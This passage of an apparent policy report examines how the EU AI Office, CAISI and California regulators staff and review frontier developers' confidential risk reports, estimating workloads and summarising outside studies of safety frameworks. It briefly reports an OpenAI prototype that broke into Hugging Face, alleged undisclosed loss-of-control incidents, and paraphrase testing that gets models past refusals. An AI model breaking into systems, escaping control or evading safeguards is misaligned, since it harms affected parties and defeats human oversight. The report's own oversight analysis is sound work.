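The post of lead scientific adviser took even longer to fill. The adviser oversees the scientific quality of the Office's work on general-purpose models, with a focus on testing them, according to a job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025). Applications closed in December 2024, but the appointment became public only around the end of July 2026. The new adviser, Alessandro Abate, is an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific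 Advisor at The AI Office*. So for almost all of the first year of Model Reports, the Office lacked the senior scientist whose job was to judge evidence from model testing.

Pay is one reason for the delays. Transformer reported that the Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Hiring also takes months, and staff must be EU citizens. The Office still recruited some strong people, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, but at least two of its staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

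That institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It has no AI law to enforce, so its experts can spend their time on research and testing. At the AI Office, some of the people who understand a model may also have to help write guidelines or prepare a legal case.

### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel gives the Office access to people it couldn't hire. Thirteen of the panel's 60 members come from outside the EU, including from Canada, the United States and China, by a count of the European Commission's list. No country may have more than three members. Most members work in universities, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Their fields include measuring computing power, testing models' abilities, and how companies secure their models, so together they could examine most parts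 of a Model Report.

Article 68 of the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests. They have also signed confidentiality declarations, which matters if they are to read unredacted reports, but there is no public record of a member reading one. The panel's best-documented contribution to supervision so far is the questions it supplied for the autumn requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

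The independence rules still leave some less obvious conflicts. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald led expert groups that wrote the Code of Practice, so they know it thoroughly but might be slow to see its faults. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models and has published principles for evaluating them from inside a company. The Office now cites those principles as an example. These ties don't make a member unfit, but someone from an evaluation group should probably stay out of any decision on which evaluators qualify. The Commission's list, which was last updated in November and may be out of date, also still included Abate, who now works for the Office that the panel is supposed to advise independently.

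The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. Article 90 of the Act lets it warn the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. An alert allows the Commission to demand documents or evaluate the model, but does not require it to.

Suppose two panel members use the released version of the 400-billion-parameter model and find that it gives detailed help with a dangerous virus, although the developer reported that it couldn't. An alert would give the Office grounds to evaluate the model without first exhausting its requests for documents. An alert could be especially useful against a developer that had never sent a Model Report. The Commission's page on the panel lists the special meeting in October but doesn't mention an alert.

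### Testing by outsiders

An outside evaluator can find out whether a model's low score was real, which a reader of the Model Report usually can't. But the company selects the evaluator, so the Office needs to know how far to trust the evaluator's work.

At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It had selected 20 organisations to take part, and experts from 19 attended. They liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test for systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational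 influence.

Financial independence is likely to be the hardest part to score. An evaluator that gets most of its income from two developers may be reluctant to upset them even if it has no formal tie to either. A public score could make weak or dependent evaluators less attractive to hire, and it would help officials decide which test results to question first. But the report gives only the Office's current views, which may change, and a score for the evaluator doesn't show whether a particular test was good.

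The Office has also begun work on a more ambitious method, the "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites proposals for an online workshop on the method in January 2027.

An embedded evaluator could check things that readers and ordinary outside testers would not see. The evaluator could draw samples from the full logs rather than rely on the five samples per test in a Model Report, look for unreported tests, and ask the engineers why they stopped testing when they did. The evaluator could also examine models that the company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

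Many details are undecided. The Office has asked how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and incident records, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Those safeguards seem necessary, because evaluators who work beside a company's staff for a year may come to share the staff's view of what is safe, or hope for a job there.

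Hungary has proposed putting the EU's own safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The evaluators would then not depend on the developer for money, though the Office would have to find the people. Martino Lena argues that access is necessary but not enough, because companies decide what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. It could help reviewers ask more precise questions.

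### CAISI's money and management

By October 2026 CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting director in November.

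Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, according to wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. It set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole, which includes CAISI's share. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates CAISI's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million federal technology loan spread over two years. ABC News reports that CAISI's British counterpart has roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million appropriation.

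Neither of those accounts gives a headcount, but IFP's cost model allows a rough estimate. It puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year, adds 10% for other overheads, and then adds 18% of that total for contractors and computing.

$15 million ÷ ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18) ≈ 33 people

At the model's ratio of six to ten technical employees for each support worker, about 30 of CAISI's staff would be technical. The true number could be quite different, especially if other agencies lend staff to CAISI.

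IFP estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and a version able to do everything in the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million. IFP's list of tasks doesn't include reviewing American developers' risk reports, so that work would cost extra. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, before Mythos showed how quickly models' hacking abilities were improving. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June, a House committee approved his bill to put CAISI into law and authorise funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)), but Congress would still have to provide the money.

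The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring CAISI influence and money. Kratsios had told Congress in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

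A reviewer must sometimes record that an important company's claim is wrong, which is harder when the reviewer's superiors are also negotiating with the company. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding.

CAISI can do more with its budget by using tests that others write. In October, Scale AI, in partnership with CAISI, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The benchmark saves CAISI some of the work of writing questions, but CAISI would still need chemists on staff who can tell whether a high score means real danger.

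### BIS and California

The number of people BIS assigned to its 2024 survey is unknown, and its draft rule didn't show how many officials would read the answers to later surveys. Congress later gave BIS a major funding increase, according to the advocacy group ARI, but by then the bureau no longer had AI reports to collect.

Cal OES has 1,914 positions in the governor's budget for 2026–27, according to the California Senate Budget Committee (2026). The agency handles wildfires, earthquakes and emergency calls, so the total doesn't show how many of its staff could understand a report on an AI model. Its acting director, Tina Curry, told senators that the budget proposed three changes to help the agency carry out new laws, according to a transcript from CalMatters. It is unclear whether SB 53 was one of those laws. Searches found no separate figure for SB 53 at either Cal OES or the Attorney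 General's office, although state budget papers may contain one.

### How much work would review take?

The AI Office hasn't published how many reports it receives, but the Code's schedule allows a rough estimate. If seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI) each filed three full Model Reports, two updates and one revised Framework in a year, the office would receive 42 documents.

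The climate reviews use nearly eight experts each, and the main work takes about a week. At that rate, reading a full report would take about eight person-weeks. The Code's guidance allows 20 business days for most evaluations, so two testers working that long on each of the four required risks would spend 32 person-weeks on a model.

| Task | Number a year | Person-weeks each | Person-weeks a year |
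|---|---|---|---|
| Read and question a full Model Report | 21 | 8 | 168 |
| Read an update | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Read a revised Framework | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Test the four required risks | 21 | 32 | 672 |
| Total | | | 896 |

The filing rates, the reading times for updates and Frameworks, and the two testers per risk are guesses. If each person works 44 weeks a year, reading everything would take about five people, and reading and testing together would take about 20. The safety unit has 38 people, so a staff shortage wouldn't justify leaving a report unread, though it could reasonably explain why the unit doesn't test every model thoroughly.

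Testing may well take longer than this. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about 23 a year. If it had about 30 technical staff, each evaluation took 1.3 years of one person's work, or about 57 weeks. That estimate is probably too high because the staff had other duties, but at that pace the AI Office would need 32 people. If Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also filed at the same rate, it would need 51, more than the whole safety unit.

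These totals leave out incident reports, investigations and the time needed to build tests. They are also calculated as if experts were interchangeable, but a hacking specialist can't easily take over a biology test. Virkkunen singled out cybersecurity among the unit's technical backgrounds, and there is no public count of the unit's biologists or chemists.

The Office could read every report and then test only the risk where the evidence looked weakest, which would take about nine people at the pace in the table. Touzet similarly recommends concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models.

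In California, reading the summaries alone would take little staff time. If seven large developers each sent Cal OES four internal-use summaries a year, and one person spent a week reading and questioning each summary, the office would need less than one full-time reader.

### More staff or more outside experts?

A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The AI Office's safety and compliance units had 72 people in July 2026 and would have about 110 if the Commission filled all 38 proposed posts. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had earlier argued that the two units needed at least 200 in total. Those numbers are higher than an estimate of 20 to 51 reviewers, but the units also have to run investigations. The July 2026 amendments to the Act also made the Office responsible for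 many AI products built on a provider's own models.

The Commission could reply that it doesn't need to employ every expert. It presented the panel's appointment in June as independent support for enforcement (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)), and it can appoint evaluators to test a model. This makes sense for rare skills, because the Office may need a virologist for three weeks a year, and a good one might not want a permanent job in Brussels.

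Most of the panel's 60 members have other jobs. If each gave the Office two weeks a year, together they would do about as much work as three full-time employees. Christoph also points out that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own team. Developers need the same evaluators for the outside tests that the Code requires, and a group that has tested a model for its developer shouldn't then check that developer's report for the regulator.

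Outside experts also need an official to read the report, pick the doubtful claim to test, arrange access to the model and decide what the result means for the company. The Office could contract out much of the 672 weeks of testing in the estimate, but it would still need its own technical staff for most of the 224 weeks of reading.

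## What has been published, and what do outside readers find?

By early December 2026, none of the authorities was known to have published a finding about a frontier developer's confidential report. CAISI publishes some evaluations, but they describe its own tests. Outsiders have had to rely on the documents that companies post on their websites, and have found vague promises, missing risk ratings and changes that the companies didn't point out.

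### What the EU keeps confidential

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. This duty protects trade secrets, source code, national security, classified information, and the authorities' own inspections and investigations. *Recital 167* gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities.

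Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This limits the damage from a leak, but someone auditing the AI Office's work years later may find an official's conclusion without the evidence behind it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement, so a foreign regulator could see a Model Report that European researchers can't.

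The article does not seem to forbid an authority from publishing a conclusion that reveals no protected information, and it expressly allows warnings. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies, because regulators may disclose only what is strictly necessary while a company can simply assert that something is a trade secret. The first claim rests on a misreading of the law, which applies the "strictly necessary" test to the data authorities request, not to what they publish. The second is more plausible, because officials who publish too much risk a lawsuit they would be unlikely to face if they published nothing.

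The Commission's only clear publication duty is to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which had not appeared by early December. Searches found no rule requiring it to publish information requests, evaluation results, orders restricting a model or fines. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, it must publish its decisions on breaches and fines. The Commission would probably announce a large fine on an AI developer anyway, but the public might never learn that it had examined a Model Report and found it adequate.

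### The Code's optional summaries

According to the European Commission's copy of the Code of Practice, signatories need to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

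The Code sets no deadline for these summaries and doesn't say who decides whether one is necessary. In practice the company decides first, and the AI Office would have to object if it disagreed. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, asked in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* for later versions of the Code to specify when companies should release summaries and what to include in them.

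A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The same classification can exempt the model from outside evaluation, so there may be neither an independent test nor a public account of the company's own tests.

### What Californians can't request

California relies more on publication, because SB 53 requires large developers to post their frameworks and transparency reports online. But the law exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and whistleblower reports from public-records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A journalist therefore can't use a records request to get a company's account of an incident or an engineer's conflicting account.

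Before officials pass incident or whistleblower reports to the legislature, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) reports that even legislators may receive redacted versions. As a result, the people best placed to ask whether Cal OES is doing its job may have little information beyond its anonymised annual summary.

### Four outside readings

Four assessments from 2025 and 2026 are especially useful for judging the documents regulators rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares public frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) grades a wider range of safety practices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how openly companies change their frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California's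 AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI in February of breaching SB 53, made a new complaint in September.

| Assessment | Documents | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks of 12 developers | 65 weighted criteria, with a quotation and reasons for each score | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), median 18% |
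| Future of Life Institute | Public material on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, plus survey answers from five | 37 indicators in six areas, graded by seven experts | C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |
| Zhu | 12 pairs of successive framework versions, from seven developers | Traces 710 commitments and compares the changes with each company's own account of them | Companies failed to identify 64% of material changes clearly |
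| Midas Project, as reported by Forlini | OpenAI's framework and its system cards for three releases | Looks for the risk tiers described in the framework | No tiers in any of the three |

None of the four assesses compliance with the whole Code. A company could score 18% on Stelling and colleagues' criteria and still meet its legal duties, because those criteria come from other industries and are more demanding than either law.

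### What the frameworks leave out

Most companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and hacking. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe", with no measurable condition.

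Frameworks were also vague about what a company would do. For decisions as important as pausing development, most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". An official would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a promise like that.

The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The Code expects a senior executive to monitor risk without also running the part of the business that creates it. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median overall score. The largest gap between the median and the best was in governance, where companies can borrow established practices from other industries without waiting for advances in AI research.

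The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who could stop a release. This agrees with the earlier study, but the institute's index sorts its framework indicators under the same four headings as that study, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The separate grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are more relevant to risk reports, and no company scored above B- in either.

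In the previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared companies' practices directly with EU rules. It concluded that the practices fell below the Code's standard, particularly on independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. Readers can check some of the comparison themselves in the institute's evidence sheet (2025), which sets passages from each framework beside individual measures in the Code.

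Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for text related to the Code's third draft, and for most measures they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They stated that they made no finding on compliance. Both results can be right, because a sentence about outside testing counts as relevant text even if it commits the company to very little.

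### Changes that companies don't point out

A regulator who reads only the latest framework can miss a promise that has disappeared. Zhu looked for these by comparing old and new versions, then checking whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would have learned of each change. Eight of the 12 revisions came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes:

- the companies clearly identified 140;
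- they mentioned the general subject of 134, but not what changed or in which direction;
- they didn't mention 118 at all.

The headline figure combines the last two groups:

(134 + 118) ÷ 392 = 64%

Counting only the changes the companies never mentioned gives 30%. Which figure to use depends on how much work readers should have to do to find a change, since someone told that a company has made its "safeguard requirements" more flexible at least knows where to look for it.

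Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. The share falls to about 48% if 173 new commitments are included. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, once tied a threshold to AI research running at about twice its 2020–2024 pace. It later dropped the number, but its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

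Anthropic has done better than its competitors in one respect, publishing marked-up texts for five of its seven revisions. It published none for its largest revision, and its explanation did not clearly identify 58 of that revision's 86 material changes.

Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both SB 53 and the Code with a general explanation of its changes, and proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. The AI Office could already compare the versions itself, probably in an afternoon.

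The numbers are approximate. Language models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only person who reviewed the results. On whether a company had announced a change, two checking models agreed with the final codes too little to meet the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a vague mention should count as an announcement, and it changed the overall rates by only a few percentage points. The models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is a slight concern because the sample includes Anthropic's own frameworks.

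### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet SB 53. In it, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four main risks in the EU's Code, including loss of control. Forlini reports that The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. But the Midas Project said that framework doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements.

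The complaint is fairly strong. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of these models and left out the result, it may have breached its duty to summarise such assessments publicly. If it made no such assessment, it may have breached its duty to follow its own framework. Outside readers can't tell from the public documents which happened, or whether OpenAI has a good answer to both charges. Cal OES or the Attorney General's office could ask for the internal assessment, but no public record shows that either has.

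### Which gaps need more than a document

Outside readers can find a missing risk tier, a vague threshold or a weakened promise from the public text alone. They can't tell from it whether the model is dangerous, because a company may have an excellent framework but test badly, or have a poor framework and a safe model.

Some gaps show up only in tests of the model. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system that sorts existing safety benchmarks under the Code's four main risks. The system gives a model each question as originally written, then as a paraphrase with the same intent, and then as part of a longer task in which the model acts as an agent. If a model refuses a dangerous request but agrees to a paraphrase, the developer's good score on the original benchmark is misleading. Outsiders can run such tests on a released model without the developer's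 help, but they normally can't switch off its safeguards, and they can't test a model that the developer uses only internally.

Outside readers need the company's records to find other gaps. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends that companies consider giving evaluators full transcripts of internal tests, which would let them verify reported results and spot faulty methods. An evaluator might discover, for instance, that a model failed a hacking test because its tools kept crashing. The transcripts could also reveal details about pathogens or ways to bypass safeguards, so the paper suggests redacting sensitive material that isn't central to the result.

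### How much this says about the confidential reports

Outside readers' findings apply most directly in California, where officials read the same published frameworks. They apply less directly to the internal-use summaries, which have no public counterpart.

In the EU, outsiders can read only what developers publish, which is a rough substitute for what the AI Office should have. For example, the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral a failing grade on safety frameworks and urged it to publish a full one. But Mistral has signed the Code, so if it has a model with systemic risk, it must give the Office a Framework, which the institute's reviewers may never have seen.

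OpenAI may also have given the AI Office the tiers that are missing from its system cards, since the Code requires tiers for the same four risks. That wouldn't answer the complaint under SB 53, but it would mean that EU officials knew more than California's.

The confidential report may therefore be better than a bad public score suggests, but a public weakness is a good reason for an official to check the same point in the confidential version. For example, if the public framework doesn't define an acceptable risk, the official can check in a few minutes whether the longer confidential one does.

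Even the public versions can be hard to track over time. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved security-audit commitments from its main policy into a separate compliance framework without connecting the two in its announcement. The compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. Companies have also become less open overall. Their average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates public disclosure about AI models, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

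### Should regulators publish what they find?

Publication lets outsiders check the regulator as well as the company. At present, they can't tell whether the regulator questions every Model Report or files them unread. Publication can also put pressure on developers, who care about their reputation with customers and recruits, and it shows competitors what is feasible.

California has a further reason to publish, because Ziosi and colleagues hope that other governments will learn from the evidence SB 53 produces, and those governments can't learn much from reports they never see. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined Cal OES, so the office now has at least one person who has thought about this in detail.

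Security is a strong reason to keep some material secret. A report that explains how testers got round a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold a regulator's conclusion, since the fact that a company's biology tests were inadequate is embarrassing but isn't a trade secret.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because a company that expects rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers to read its report will probably describe its weaknesses as vaguely as it can. California's lawsuit gives this some support, since OpenAI allegedly told investigators about far more loss-of-control incidents than it had disclosed publicly. But the investigators had a subpoena, which may explain the difference better than confidentiality does. The candour argument for secrecy is stronger for CAISI, which depends on companies' goodwill,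 than for the European Commission, which can now demand answers and fine a company for false ones.

A regulator can avoid much of this conflict by publishing its findings and keeping the company's report confidential. The climate reviews already work this way, and there is a precedent in AI. The research group METR received nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report and could publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR had no legal power to demand this, so a regulator with such power should be able to do at least as much.

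A published finding could be a page long. It might record that reviewers tested the company's claim about biological weapons and disagreed with it, and that the company then added a safeguard. None of that would help an attacker, particularly if the regulator waited to publish until the company had fixed the problem. If the AI Office receives 21 full Model Reports a year, as estimated earlier, it would have to write fewer than two such pages a month.

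*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favors detailed public reports at least every quarter, because other developers can learn from them how evaluators found a weakness. It acknowledges that these reports take more work, carry more risk of exposing secrets and may discourage companies from taking part. A clause letting a company withdraw would make participation easier, but the company could use it to suppress a bad result. The paper therefore prioritizes guaranteeing that developers can't block publication over making the reports longer.

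Companies could also publish redacted versions of their own confidential reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests companies draw on the quarterly reports they already have to write under California's and New York's laws, which would keep the extra cost low. It argues that companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them, but also says they could understate risks if nobody outside the company can check. Cal OES could reduce that danger by comparing each public version with the confidential one and saying publicly whether the company left out anything important.
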